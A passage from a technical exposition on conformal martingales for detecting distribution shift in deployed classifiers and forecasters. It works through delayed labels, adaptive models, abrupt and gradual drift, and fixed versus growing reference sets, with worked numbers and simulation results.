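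In the same experiment, the ordinary martingale raised false alarms in 10% of the runs with 4,000 reference images, above its 5% limit. The excess may be chance. The 150 runs combined 15 corruptions with ten random seeds, so if runs with the same seed shared their clean images, a false alarm on one seed would occur in 15 runs, which is exactly 10%.

Bar and colleagues had already proposed an entropy monitor in 2024. They estimate the distribution of the entropy from clean, unlabeled images and convert each new entropy into its rank u in that distribution. The gambler then places a bet that is linear in u, and an algorithm adjusts its slope ε after each image. Her wealth grew even when the only change was the mildest increase in brightness. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of clean entropies is known exactly. Shaer and colleagues show that estimating it from a fixed sample without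 correction raises the false-alarm rate above its limit, even when the sample is large.

Bar and colleagues warn that a label shift may also trigger their monitor. If a classifier is usually sure about cats and unsure about dogs, an increase in dog pictures raises the average entropy even if the pictures are as clear as before. For future work, they suggest either resampling the stream to keep the predicted classes balanced or weighting the clean entropies by how much more common each class has become, much as WATCH weights its reference scores by how common the inputs have become. Weighting requires estimating the new class frequencies, which is hard when the images' appearance is also changing.

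The same approach could work for language models, but there is much less evidence. Shaer and colleagues list a language model's verbalized confidence, meaning the confidence level written in its output, among the scores their test could use, but their experiments cover only simulated numbers and images. Such a score might be coarse. If the output gives 90% confidence for nearly every answer, nearly all the scores tie, and the p-values are mostly random numbers.

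### Labels that arrive late

A user who eventually gets labels can run an input-only martingale immediately and a labeled one, for example on residuals, as the labels arrive. If both martingales are valid and each raises an alarm at a wealth of 40, the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%. The input-only martingale is valid if the inputs are exchangeable. The validity of the labeled one also depends on the order in which the labels arrive.

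If the data are exchangeable and the label delays are independent of them, the labeled martingale remains valid when it processes observations in the order their labels arrive. Reordering exchangeable data without regard to their values leaves them exchangeable. The delays postpone detection but do not cause false alarms.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a similar result for a language model that retrieves documents before it answers. Its test isn't a conformal martingale, and it needs labels because it bets that the system now misses more often than an agreed rate. The test updates its wealth in the order the labels arrive and sets each bet before the next batch comes in. The guarantee holds if the misses are independent of one another and of the whole schedule of delays.

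Fraud often breaks this condition. Suppose a bank reviews 100 suspicious payments a day, 20% of which are fraudulent. Honest customers confirm their payments within a day, but the bank needs 30 days to establish fraud. The bank starts a label-only martingale that scores fraud as 1 and anything else as 0, using a large archive of completed cases as its reference set.

For the first 30 days, every label that arrives belongs to an honest payment. Frauds make up the top fifth of the archive, so the new p-values all lie below about 0.8. A gambler who multiplies her wealth by 1.25 for such p-values and loses everything otherwise is making a fair bet under exchangeability, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Here she wins every time, so her wealth grows from 1 to more than 20 after 14 labels, even though the share of fraud among the payments has not changed.

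The problem can come back whenever the number of payments changes. If the bank suddenly reviews 200 payments a day, it receives 160 honest labels a day but still only 20 fraud labels, because those come from payments a month earlier. Fraud's share of the arriving labels falls from 20% to 11%, then returns to 20% after 30 days. At the hospital, recovery time is both the label and the delay, so the first patients to report back are always those who recovered fastest.

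The bank can avoid this problem by processing the payments in their original order and waiting equally long for each one. If it waits 30 days before using any payment, 20% of the labels are frauds from the start. If some frauds take longer to surface, the bank can define the label as "fraud discovered within 30 days", which it knows for every payment by then. If the payments and their delays are jointly exchangeable, these labels are exchangeable too, however strongly the delay depends on the fraud. With this method, the test runs 30 days behind the payments. The martingale will also respond if the bank's investigators become slower, since fewer frauds then surface in that time.

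In the literature on conformal prediction, a "weak teacher" is one that provides labels late or leaves some out. The review *Conformal Prediction* says that conformal predictors still work with weak teachers, but that their error rates are then guaranteed only in the long run. This guarantee is too weak for a martingale, because an early run of unrepresentative labels can raise a false alarm.

The martingale can stay valid when some labels are missing. If the bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent for only some payments, and the chance of learning this depends on the payment in the same way throughout, the labeled payments are still independent draws from one distribution. The martingale then monitors that distribution, which may differ from the distribution of all payments. If customers report only frauds above $100, a wave of smaller frauds won't appear in the labeled data. The martingale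 can also raise an alarm when customers change which frauds they report, even if the frauds themselves stay the same.

Labels also let the user check whether a shift has hurt the model, which an input-only alarm can't do. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that raises an alarm only for harmful shifts. It does so when a lower confidence bound on the model's error rate since deployment exceeds an upper confidence bound on its error rate before deployment by more than a tolerance that the user sets, such as five percentage points. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the user can check it after every label.

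On handwritten digits with three kinds of corruption and a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digits sideways consistently raised an alarm, though this is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. In another experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog to photographs and monitored how often prediction sets missed the true label. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. An input-only martingale might have raised alarms for all of these corruptions.

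The test can process late labels in batches, but the order in which they arrive can mislead it. If customers complain about wrong decisions immediately and nobody confirms the right ones for weeks, the first labels exaggerate the error rate. Using each label only after a fixed waiting period solves this problem. If a test on the inputs alone raises an alarm in the meantime, the user can pay for some labels earlier, ideally for a random sample of the new cases.

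### Models that adapt while a martingale monitors them

So far the model that produces the scores has stayed fixed. Some systems adapt to the stream without labels, and Bar and colleagues use their entropy monitor to steer such a system. After each image, the current bet gives an estimate of how the entropies have shifted. The system converts the rank u of the new entropy into

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u

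and takes the clean entropy at rank Q(u) as its target. If ε = 1 and the new entropy has rank 0.7, then Q(u) = 0.245 + 0.35 = 0.595, so the target is the entropy at about the 60th percentile of clean images. A small change to the network's normalization layers moves its entropy toward the target. If ε = 0, the gambler isn't betting, Q(u) = u, and the system does not change the network.

With this method, the vision transformer's accuracy on the most corrupted images rose from 51.65% to 67.36%, while the best competing method reached 64.14%. A different network's accuracy rose less, from 31.44% to 38.90%, and the best competing method reached 38.63%. On clean images, ε stayed near zero and the model barely changed.

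The adaptation also slows the wealth's growth by returning the entropies to their old distribution. When the wealth stops growing, the corruption may have disappeared or the network may have adapted to it. The entropies can also return to normal while many predictions are still wrong.

Adaptation can also cause false alarms. When the model changes, the scores can change even though the data have not, and the scores are then no longer exchangeable. Han and colleagues demonstrated this in 2026 with three pretrained models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series. They added a small learner that corrects the forecasts as the true values arrive. The score was the squared error of the corrected forecast, divided by the learner's own estimate of the noise. A martingale on these scores triggered protective responses, such as resetting the learner. Unlike entropy, these scores use labels,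 but the reasoning applies to any score from a model that changes along the stream.

In a simulation where the process never changed, the martingale raised 33 to 42 alarms in each of 60 runs. The cause was the learner's estimate of the noise, which started about three times too high and was still falling when monitoring began. Each score was an error divided by this estimate, so the scores rose even though the errors stayed the same size. The average score rose only from 90.2 to 96.1, less than half a standard deviation, but that was enough that new scores tended to rank high.

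When Han and colleagues held the estimate at its wrong initial value, the martingale raised alarms in only 1 to 3 of the 60 runs, within the 5% limit. A constant error in the scale doesn't matter because it multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves their ranks unchanged. They also shuffled the simulated stream, making the data exchangeable by construction, and the complete system still raised alarms in all 60 runs, while a version that didn't learn its settings did so in 1 of 60. In the simulation, starting the estimate at its true value also reduced the alarms to 2 of 60 runs, and a longer warm-up eliminated them.

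Holding the noise estimate fixed did not help on real data, such as weather records and electricity use. The martingale still raised alarms in all 45 runs without artificial corruption. One reason is that successive forecasts overlap. A forecast made today for the next 96 hours and one made an hour later share 95 of those hours, so a single unusual hour raises 96 scores in a row. In a simulation with the correct model and no learning, a standard martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs without this overlap and in 58 or 59 with it. Using only every 96th score removes the overlap and, in this simulation, restores the guarantee.

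The errors of the original forecasting models, without any learner, also led to alarms in all 45 runs, so the alarms on real data did not require adaptation. Weather and electricity use depend on their own past, so their forecast errors may not be exchangeable either, and nobody knows whether the processes stayed the same.

The false alarms did harm because they triggered resets. On the weather data, the system reset the learner after a brief disturbance. With one of the forecasting models, the final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for the same learner without the martingale. With the other two, the error grew until Han and colleagues stopped the run.

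Adaptation also hid real changes. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into the data and ran a related detector on the errors of the frozen forecasting model and the adapted one. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none on the adapted model's. Without the added change, it raised no alarms on the frozen model's errors, though its usual guarantee doesn't apply because the data are dependent.

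A system that adapts can therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model to compute the monitored scores, while the adapted version makes the predictions. An image classifier would then run two networks on every picture. The entropies from the frozen network are exchangeable whenever the pictures are, and they continue to show the corruption after the adapted network has adjusted to it.

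## Abrupt changes and why the evidence for them fades

Freezing the model keeps the scores comparable over time. After a sudden change, however, an ordinary conformal martingale still adds new data to its reference set, so later observations look less unusual than the first few did.

Suppose a stream follows one distribution for T observations and another after that. The procedure ranks the m-th observation after the change among T old scores and m new ones, including its own. Old scores therefore make up T/(T + m) of the reference set.

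If the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1, a new score exceeds an old one with probability 0.76 and another new one with probability 0.5. The average p-value of the m-th new observation after T old ones is therefore 0.5 + 0.26 · T/(T + m).

| New observations so far | Old share | Average p-value | Best growth rate (nats) | Total evidence since the change (nats) |
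|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
| T | 50% | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.22 T |
| 3T | 25% | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.34 T |
| 9T | 10% | 0.53 | 0.006 | 0.43 T |
| Ever more | Towards 0 | Towards 0.5 | Towards 0 | Towards 0.5 T |

The last two columns assume that T is large and that the gambler always places the ideal bet. The growth rate falls much faster than the average p-value because, for small deviations from uniformity, the evidence is proportional to the square of the deviation, so halving the old share cuts the growth rate to about a quarter.

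Shaer and colleagues call this effect test-time contamination. They simulated a reference set of 100 standard normal scores, followed by 300 more from the same distribution and then 2,000 with mean 1. The running average of ten p-values jumped at the change and then fell back towards 0.5. The formula above gives an average p-value of 0.54 at the end of this stream.

A gambler who never adjusts her bet eventually starts losing again. With the linear bet 1 + (p − 0.5), she gains about 0.21 nats per observation just after the change, but she loses on average once new observations outnumber old ones by roughly six to one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that any fixed bet, other than not betting, eventually loses at the same rate as if there had been no change. For this bet, that rate is 0.045 nats per observation, so her wealth halves about every 15 observations. Because her current wealth may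 be close to zero long after the change, the highest wealth so far is the better record, and Ville's inequality covers it.

### A limit on the total evidence

The last row of the table is a special case of a general limit. To derive it, compare the real stream with an imaginary one that has followed the new distribution from its first observation. The imaginary stream is exchangeable, so the gambler's wealth W at any fixed time averages 1 on it. Multiplying the probabilities of the imaginary stream by W therefore gives another probability distribution. The KL divergence from the real stream to that distribution cannot be negative, which means

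0 ≤ KL(real‖imaginary) − (average of ln W on the real stream).

The two streams differ only in their first T observations, so KL(real‖imaginary) is T times the divergence for a single observation. Hence

average of ln W ≤ T · KL(before‖after).

This limit holds for every score and betting strategy, however long the stream continues. It also holds for a gambler who starts betting only at the change, so it applies to the evidence that accumulates after the change.

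In the normal example, KL(before‖after) is 0.5 nats, so the average logarithm of the wealth has a limit of 0.5T. A wealth of 20 requires 3 nats, which the average never reaches with fewer than six old observations. If the mean moves by only 0.1, the divergence is 0.005 nats and the average needs about 600 old observations to reach 3 nats. With fewer, individual runs can still exceed the average, but an alarm depends on chance.

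This limit uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that sets the growth rate just after a change. If the standard deviation doubles, a gambler with a large reference set at first gains 0.81 nats per new observation, but her total gain can't exceed 0.32T nats on average. If it halves, she at first gains 0.32 nats per observation, but the limit is 0.81T.

The limit is finite only if the new distribution can still produce the kinds of observations the old one did. Suppose five zeros are followed by only ones. The ideal bet multiplies the wealth by (5 + m)/m at the m-th one, so the total is 252 after five ones and about 97 million after a hundred. The factors approach 1, but their product grows without bound. If the new distribution overlaps well with the old data, as after a small change in the mean, the product stays bounded.

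### What no detector can do about an early change

The same comparison limits every other detector whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% under any stable distribution. Because the real and the imaginary stream differ only in their first T observations, the probability of ever detecting the change is at most that of the best 5% test which looks at those T observations and knows both distributions. For normal data with standard deviation 1, the highest possible probabilities are:

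| Change in the mean | After 5 observations | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 72% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas published an impossibility result that generalizes the first row. It assumes that the observations are independent and that the distribution changes once, at a fixed time T, in an infinite stream. It also assumes that the set of distributions the user considers possible is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The detector must stay within its limit on false alarms, say 5%, under every distribution in the set.

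By convexity, for every old distribution there are new ones that the detector catches with probability arbitrarily close to 5%. For example, the new distribution can be a mixture of 99.9% of the old one and 0.1% of any other. Even if the stream had followed this mixture from the start, there would be a 95% probability that its first 50 observations all came from the old distribution. Those observations therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a change took place.

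The theorem still allows early changes to be detected, and the table shows that large changes are easy to detect after 50 observations. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that if the new distribution produces only observations that were possible before, no such detector catches the change with certainty, since the first T observations may by chance look as if they came from the new distribution. And if everything that was possible before remains possible, the value of any e-process stays finite forever. The limit on the average logarithm of a conformal martingale is a numerical counterpart of this second result.

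The key assumption is that the user doesn't know the old distribution. Someone who knows it can bet on the likelihood ratio of new to old at every step, and her wealth grows without limit after the change. Having an archive of comparable past data comes close to knowing the old distribution, because it makes T larger.

### Fifty runs with an early label shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal martingales on a sharp, harmful shift of this kind. They raised the share of class 1 from 25% to 75% for their simulated classifier of two overlapping classes. The score was the total probability the classifier gave to the true label and all less probable ones. With two classes, this is 1 when the classifier is right and the probability of the true label when it is wrong. Each martingale averaged many power functions that favor low p-values, which amounts to betting that errors will become more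 common.

In one version of the experiment, the shift was present from the first observation. The martingales did not grow, which is expected when all observations are independent draws from one distribution. In the other version, 100 observations from the old distribution came before the shift. The martingales did better, but only a small fraction of them detected the shift.

The limit on total evidence explains the second result. The classifier's error rate rises from 12.7% to 26%, which gives a KL(before‖after) of about 0.053 nats if we count only whether each prediction is right or wrong. The probabilities attached to the errors add very little. With 100 old observations, a gambler who knew both error rates could collect at most about 5.3 nats on average, even on an endless stream. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes 3 nats, and a gambler who has to learn the right bet loses some of the 5.3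 nats while learning it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that conformal martingales are inferior to their test when a sharp shift comes early in a model's deployment. That is true in these experiments, but their test also had 1,000 labeled observations from the old distribution, which it used to estimate the original error rate. If the martingales had started with those observations in their reference set, the limit on their evidence would have been about 53 nats. The comparison therefore shows more about how much the old data matter than about which method uses them better.

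### Wealth lost before a late change

A late change leaves plenty of old data, but the gambler can lose money for a long time before it. In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and have a density proportional to eˣ afterwards. The gambler always uses the bet proportional to eᵖ, which is ideal just after the change, when the reference set still contains only old data.

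Before the change, she loses 0.041 nats per observation on average, so if the change comes after T observations, her log wealth is then about −0.041T. Even if every later p-value were 1, the highest possible, she would gain only 0.459 nats per observation. She therefore needs at least 0.041T/0.459 ≈ 0.09T more observations to get back to where she started. For T = 100,000, the delay is at least about 9,000 observations.

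Just after the change she gains 0.041 nats per observation on average, as much as she used to lose, so without dilution she would need about as many new observations as old ones to recover. But dilution lowers the average p-value towards 0.5, and her gains stop when the new observations are almost as numerous as the old. By then she has won back only about 0.016T of the 0.041T nats she lost. Her wealth then declines again, so for large T she will almost certainly never raise an alarm.

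Splitting the money between several bets doesn't necessarily help. In another example from the paper, the gambler puts half her money on the same bet and half on one that favors low p-values. Both halves shrink while the distribution stays the same, and the delay still grows at least in proportion to T.

Small bets help. With the straight line 1 + ε(p − 0.5), the loss per stable observation is about ε²/24, while the gain from a change is proportional to ε. In the example where the mean moves by 1, the best ε for a change followed by r new observations gives about 0.4 · r²/(T + r) nats. Reaching a wealth of 20 then takes about 2.7√T new observations. If T is 10,000, that is about 270 observations, and the best ε is 0.08. The gambler doesn't know the best ε beforehand, but she can spread her money over many sizes of bet. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that for sufficiently rich mixtures, any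 delay that grows somewhat faster than √(T ln T) is enough. A delay proportional to T therefore comes from a poorly chosen bet, and a martingale can avoid it even if it starts at the first observation.

### Starting afresh at every observation

The gambler can do much better than √T by dividing her starting money into envelopes, one for each future observation, and opening the k-th envelope only when observation k arrives. Money in a closed envelope is not bet, so if the change comes after T observations, the money in envelope T + 1 is still intact.

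The contents of the envelopes are fixed in advance and add up to 1. Under exchangeability each open envelope is a martingale from the moment it opens, so the total is a martingale too, and the alarm at a total of 20 keeps its 5% limit. The cost is that each envelope contains very little. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the amounts

w_k = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k),

which shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. The envelope that opens after 10,000 observations contains about a millionth of the money, so it has to grow by 13.7 nats before it is worth 1 and by 3 more to reach 20. At 0.5 nats per observation this takes about 33 observations, compared with 6 for a gambler who knew when the change would come.

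The sleeping account of the Sleeper/Stayer strategy works the same way but releases a constant 0.1% of its remaining money in each round. The money released just after the change therefore has to make up about 7.9 nats if T is 1,000, 16.9 if T is 10,000 and 107 if T is 100,000, compared with 10.8, 13.7 and 16.4 for the envelopes. The constant rate is better for changes within the first few thousand observations and much worse for very late ones.

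The envelopes lose about ln T nats, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, and also Liu and colleagues, prove that no method can avoid a loss of that order. To see why, suppose a stable stream is divided into 1,000 stretches of 30 observations. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, it is at most 0.005% in at least one stretch. If a detector usually catches a change that starts with that stretch before the stretch ends, it must be up to 20,000 times as likely to raise an alarm there as it is on stable data. That takes about 10 nats, and every tenfold increase in the number of stretches adds another 2.3.

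Bhattacharyya and Ramdas compared restarted and ordinary martingales on normally distributed data whose mean moved from 0 to 1.2. They ran 50 streams for each value of T and stopped each one after 5T new observations. An undetected change counted as a delay of 5T. The table gives the share of changes detected and the median delay.

| Observations before the change | Ordinary, detected | Restarted, detected | Restarted, median delay |
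|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | 1,250 (the maximum) |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas report that restarting makes detection up to about 350 times faster, but that factor depends on where they stopped the streams. At T = 2,000, for example, the ordinary martingale's delay counts as 10,000 only because monitoring ended there, so a longer simulation would have produced a larger factor.

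The betting function, f(p) = 0.15 · p^(−0.85), was also an unusually poor choice for an ordinary martingale, because it loses money unless the p-value is below about 0.11. On stable data it loses 1.05 nats per observation, so the wealth falls by about two thirds at every step. After the change it gains at most about 0.28 nats per observation. (By the paper's formula, a rising mean produces high p-values, on which this bet would lose, so the simulations presumably ranked the scores in the opposite direction.) An ordinary martingale with smaller bets would have done far better, though it would still have fallen behind for late changes.

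Restarting protects the betting capital, but the reference set still fills with new data. This presumably explains why the restarted martingale missed 72% of the changes after 250 observations. The envelopes opened near the change had to grow by more than 11 nats, and the evidence faded before most of them did.

A user who can tolerate occasional false alarms can put one unit of money in every envelope. The total is then no longer a martingale, but if the alarm is raised when it reaches γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ observations, and the probability of one within the first m observations is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 observations is at most 1%. The reset that Volkhonskiy and colleagues used is similar and, like the CUSUM rule, compares the current wealth with its lowest value so far.

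### A reference set that never grows

The other remedy is to keep new observations out of the reference set, as the martingale of Shaer and colleagues does. If the procedure always ranks new scores against the same n old ones, the average p-value after a change stays at its initial level, 0.76 in the normal example, and the evidence doesn't fade.

A fixed reference set can cause false alarms because its chance errors push all later ranks in the same direction. With 100 reference scores, the average p-value on stable data typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. A gambler who discovers the direction of this error can bet on it at every step. With n reference scores, her growth rate averages about 1/(2n) nats per observation, so she reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 6n stable observations, or 600 when n is 100. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, a martingale that ranked against a fixed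 set without any correction exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit even with large reference sets.

Their correction uses a confidence band. Let F(x) be the true share of the old distribution at or below x, and let F̂(x) be the share of the n reference scores at or below x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

c = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

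at every x simultaneously. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, c is 0.039. The p-value is now p̂ = F̂(x), and up to a scaling constant the betting function is

1 + ε(p̂ − 0.5) − |ε|c.

The last term lowers the factor in proportion to the size of the bet. On stable data F(x) averages 0.5, so if the band is correct, p̂ averages within c of 0.5. Errors in the reference set can then add at most |ε|c to the gambler's expected gain, and the last term subtracts exactly that much. With ε = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.7, the factor is 1.08 instead of 1.10. Her wealth cannot rise on average unless the distribution has changed, so Ville's inequality applies again. In the simulations, the corrected martingale's false alarm rate stayed at or below 5% for every size of reference set.

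As in the experiment with corrupted photographs, the tax hides changes that move the average p-value by less than c. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, the mean has to move by at least about:

| Reference scores | Smallest detectable change in the mean |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |

A smaller change typically stays undetected no matter how long it lasts. With 100 old scores, an ordinary martingale can in principle gain 4.5 nats of evidence from a change of 0.3, whereas the fixed-reference martingale gains none.

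Shaer and colleagues compared the fixed-reference and ordinary martingales on immediate and delayed changes, using 1,000 standard normal reference scores and 100 streams for each setting. When the mean changed at the first test observation, the fixed-reference martingale detected the change sooner and more often for every size of change they tried. It was also faster when the mean moved to 2 after 200, 400 or 600 stable observations. In principle, a long stable period favors the ordinary martingale, because its reference set keeps growing with pre-change data while the fixed set stays at 1,000 scores, but delays of up to 600 observations were too short to make it the faster method.

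This martingale can grow without limit after a change. Shaer and colleagues prove that if the change is large enough to exceed the tax, the alarm eventually sounds with probability 1. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the proof, like the limit on false alarms, takes the reference set as given. With probability up to δ the band is wrong, and the wealth may then grow on stable data too. Liu and colleagues calculate that the overall probability of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, where α is the limit when the band is correct. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, as in these simulations, that is 14.5%. Reducing δ to 1% lowers the overall limit to about 6%, but with 1,000 reference scores it also raises c to 0.051 and the smallest detectable change in the mean from 0.14 to 0.18.

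With a fixed reference set, the gambler can still lose money before a late change, and the tax adds to her losses. Shaer and colleagues therefore don't bet when their algorithm proposes an ε below 0.1. This slows the losses, but a higher cut-off also delays the first bets after a change. Liu and colleagues measured the median delay after stable periods of different lengths, and after 4,000 stable observations it was about nine times as long.

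Their own method combines a fixed reference set with restarting. They treat each bet as an investment in three assets: cash, an asset that pays what the largest bet on high p-values would pay after tax, and an equivalent asset for low p-values. Any taxed bet is a mixture of cash and one of the other two, so the gambler can use established methods for choosing a portfolio without knowing how prices will move. The gambler starts a new portfolio at every observation, using money set aside in advance and held in cash until then. The method needs no cut-off or other tuning beyond α and δ. After 4,000 to 8,000 stable observations, it detected changes two to five times as fast as the earlier martingales, and its delay hardly depended on when the change came.

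## Gradual, temporary and recurring change

After a jump, new scores fill the reference set and the evidence fades. Under a steady drift, the average score in the reference set lags further and further behind the newest score, so each observation provides more evidence than the one before.

### A mean that rises steadily

Suppose the t-th score is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean λt, where λ = 0.001. The mean is then 1 at observation 1,000 and 3 at observation 3,000.

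If the reference set is fixed and was drawn at the start, when the mean was still 0, the difference between the newest score and a reference score is normal with mean λt and variance 2. The newest score is therefore higher with probability Φ(λt/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This probability is also the average p-value, which is Φ(0.71) = 0.76 at observation 1,000 and Φ(2.12) = 0.98 at observation 3,000.

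In a growing reference set, score i has mean λi, so the newest score exceeds it with probability Φ(λ(t − i)/√2). This is high for the oldest scores and close to one half for the most recent ones. Averaging over all i gives

average p-value ≈ Φ(a) − (φ(0) − φ(a))/a, with a = λt/√2,

where φ is the standard normal density. At observation 1,000, a is 0.707 and the formula gives 0.760 − (0.399 − 0.311)/0.707 ≈ 0.64. At observation 3,000 it gives 0.81.

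| Observation | Average p-value, fixed reference set | Average p-value, growing reference set | Best growth rate, growing set (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 1 | 0.94 | 1.9 |

While the drift is small, the deviation from 0.5 is half as large with the growing set as with the fixed set, because the growing set's average score has moved half as far as the newest score. The best growth rate is then about (λt)²/8 nats per observation. Later it rises more slowly, roughly as the logarithm of λt.

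The early growth adds up to λ²t³/24 nats after t observations. For λ = 0.001 this reaches 3 nats, enough for a wealth of 20, at about observation 420, when the mean has moved by only 0.42. A drift ten times slower takes less than five times as long, about 1,900 observations. The martingale can detect this kind of drift even when it begins with the first observation and the stream has no stable period, whereas it cannot detect a jump that happened before the first observation.

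*A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2022) calls this kind of change incremental and reserves "gradual" for a stream in which observations of the old kind become rarer and observations of a new kind more common. If the new kind has mean 1 and its share rises from 0 to 100% over 1,000 observations, the average p-value at the end is 0.63, almost the same as for the moving mean. The two kinds of change differ when the old and new distributions are far apart. If the new kind has mean 5, half of the reference set is of that kind by the end, so the growth rate can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A mean that has moved from 0 to 5 in small steps allows a growth rate of 1.2 nats, because hardly any past score is as high as the newest.

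### Simulated drifts with two kinds of reference set

Shaer and colleagues simulated 100 streams with this kind of drift for each of several values of λ. The fixed-reference and ordinary martingales both started with 1,000 standard normal reference scores and learned the slope of a straight-line bet in the same way. The fixed-reference martingale detected the drift faster and more often.

The average p-values alone would not predict this. With λ = 0.001, the average after 500 drifting observations is 0.64 with the fixed set and 0.62 with the growing set, which still consists mostly of the original 1,000 scores. The fixed-reference martingale must also allow 0.039 for possible errors in its reference set. With that allowance, its advantage begins only at about observation 700, by which time a well-placed bet on the ordinary p-values would usually have raised the alarm.

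The size of the bets may explain the difference. Shaer and colleagues keep ε between −0.5 and 0.5 and multiply the fixed-reference bet by a constant, about 1.86 here. If their ordinary martingale used the same range of ε without the constant, its steepest bet was about half as steep as the steepest fixed-reference bet. The experiment shows that a fixed reference set works well under drift, but it may exaggerate the disadvantage of a growing one.

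### Drift that stops

If the mean rises to 1 over the first 1,000 observations and stays there, the stream then behaves as it would after a jump. The average p-value falls from 0.64 to 0.57 after another 1,000 observations and to 0.51 after 9,000.

The total evidence is limited here too, as it is after a jump. The KL divergence between the i-th observation and one from a hypothetical stream with mean 1 throughout is (1 − λi)²/2, and these divergences sum to about 167 nats over the first 1,000 observations. For a jump from 0 to 1 after 1,000 observations, the limit would be 500 nats, because all the earlier observations would have mean 0.

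In general, a drift by D standard deviations over L observations from the start of the stream allows at most LD²/6 nats of evidence on average. A drift of 0.1 over 300 observations allows only 0.5 nats, so an alarm is unlikely however long monitoring continues. The same drift spread over 1,800 observations allows 3 nats. For the same total change, a slower drift provides more evidence because it leaves more old data, but the evidence takes longer to collect.

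### Change that passes

A heat wave brings older patients to a clinic for two weeks, and then the usual patients return. This stream differs from one that followed the usual distribution throughout only in the r observations from the heat wave, so the average logarithm of the wealth cannot exceed r · KL(temporary‖usual). If the mean score rises from 0 to 1 during the heat wave, each heat-wave patient adds at most 0.5 nats, and with fewer than six of them the average cannot reach 3 nats.

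The gambler can lose these gains soon after the change passes. With the straight-line bet 1 + (p − 0.5) and a large reference set, ten unusual patients raise her log wealth by about 2.1 nats. If she keeps the same bet afterwards, she loses 0.045 nats per patient, which erases the gain after about 47 patients. A user who checks the wealth once a month could miss the episode, which is another reason to record the highest wealth so far.

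The return to normal also has a weak effect on the p-values. If 200 unusual patients followed 1,000 usual ones, the next usual patient ranks below most of the 200, and the average p-value is 0.46. It then climbs back to 0.5 as more usual patients arrive. The effect is much stronger if the clinic responded to the first alarm by retraining its model and starting a new reference set in the middle of the heat wave. Usual patients then look unusual compared with the new reference set, so their return produces a second jump.

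### Two regimes that alternate

Suppose the mean score alternates between 0 and 1 in long blocks of equal length. After many blocks, half the reference set comes from each regime, and p-values average 0.63 in the higher regime and 0.37 in the lower one. Over a full cycle, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a gambler who always places the same bet loses money, as if the scores had never shifted.

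The change is still visible in the order of the p-values. A gambler who knows which regime is current can gain 0.11 nats per observation, compared with 0.5 just after the first switch. With two regimes, the gain cannot exceed ln 2 nats, however different they are, because half of the reference set always resembles the newest score. With ten equally common regimes, the limit is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

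A gambler who doesn't know the regime learns of each switch only by losing money. With its 1% transfers, the Simple Jumper loses several nats before most of its capital is betting in the right direction again. By a rough calculation, it profits only if the blocks last longer than 40 or 50 observations. With blocks of 500, it gains nearly 40 nats per block. If a fair coin picks the regime separately for every observation, the observations are independent draws from one mixture, so there is no shift to detect.

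An alarm at each switch is not very useful if every alarm means training a new model. Eliades and Papadopoulos (2025), in *A Conformal Martingales Approach for Recurrent Concept Drift*, keep all earlier models in a pool so that they can be reused. After an alarm, their procedure uses a conformal martingale to test whether a window of recent data is exchangeable with the window that came just after a stored model's training set. It reuses the model if the martingale gives no evidence against exchangeability and the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, is high enough on the current window. Otherwise it trains a new model.

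On three public data streams, this cut the number of retraining events by up to 94% and the number of wasted training examples by 22% to 33%. Accuracy was less than three percentage points lower than with retraining every time.

The F1 condition is necessary because a martingale that stays low is weak evidence that two windows are alike. If each window held 100 scores and the means differed by 0.3, even ideal bets would gain only about 2.25 nats on average, so the procedure would usually accept the old model. Checking the old model's predictions on current data guards against this error but requires labels.

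### Scores that follow the drift

The calculations so far use fixed scores, but an online martingale's scores change as data arrive and may follow the drift.

Suppose the observations have mean λt at time t, and the score is the distance from a center. An inductive martingale fixes the center at 0, the mean at the start. An online martingale uses the average of all observations so far, which is λt/2 by time t. This puts the newest observation half as far from the center as in the inductive case, and the oldest observations equally far on the other side.

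| Observation | Average p-value, center fixed at the start | Average p-value, center recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

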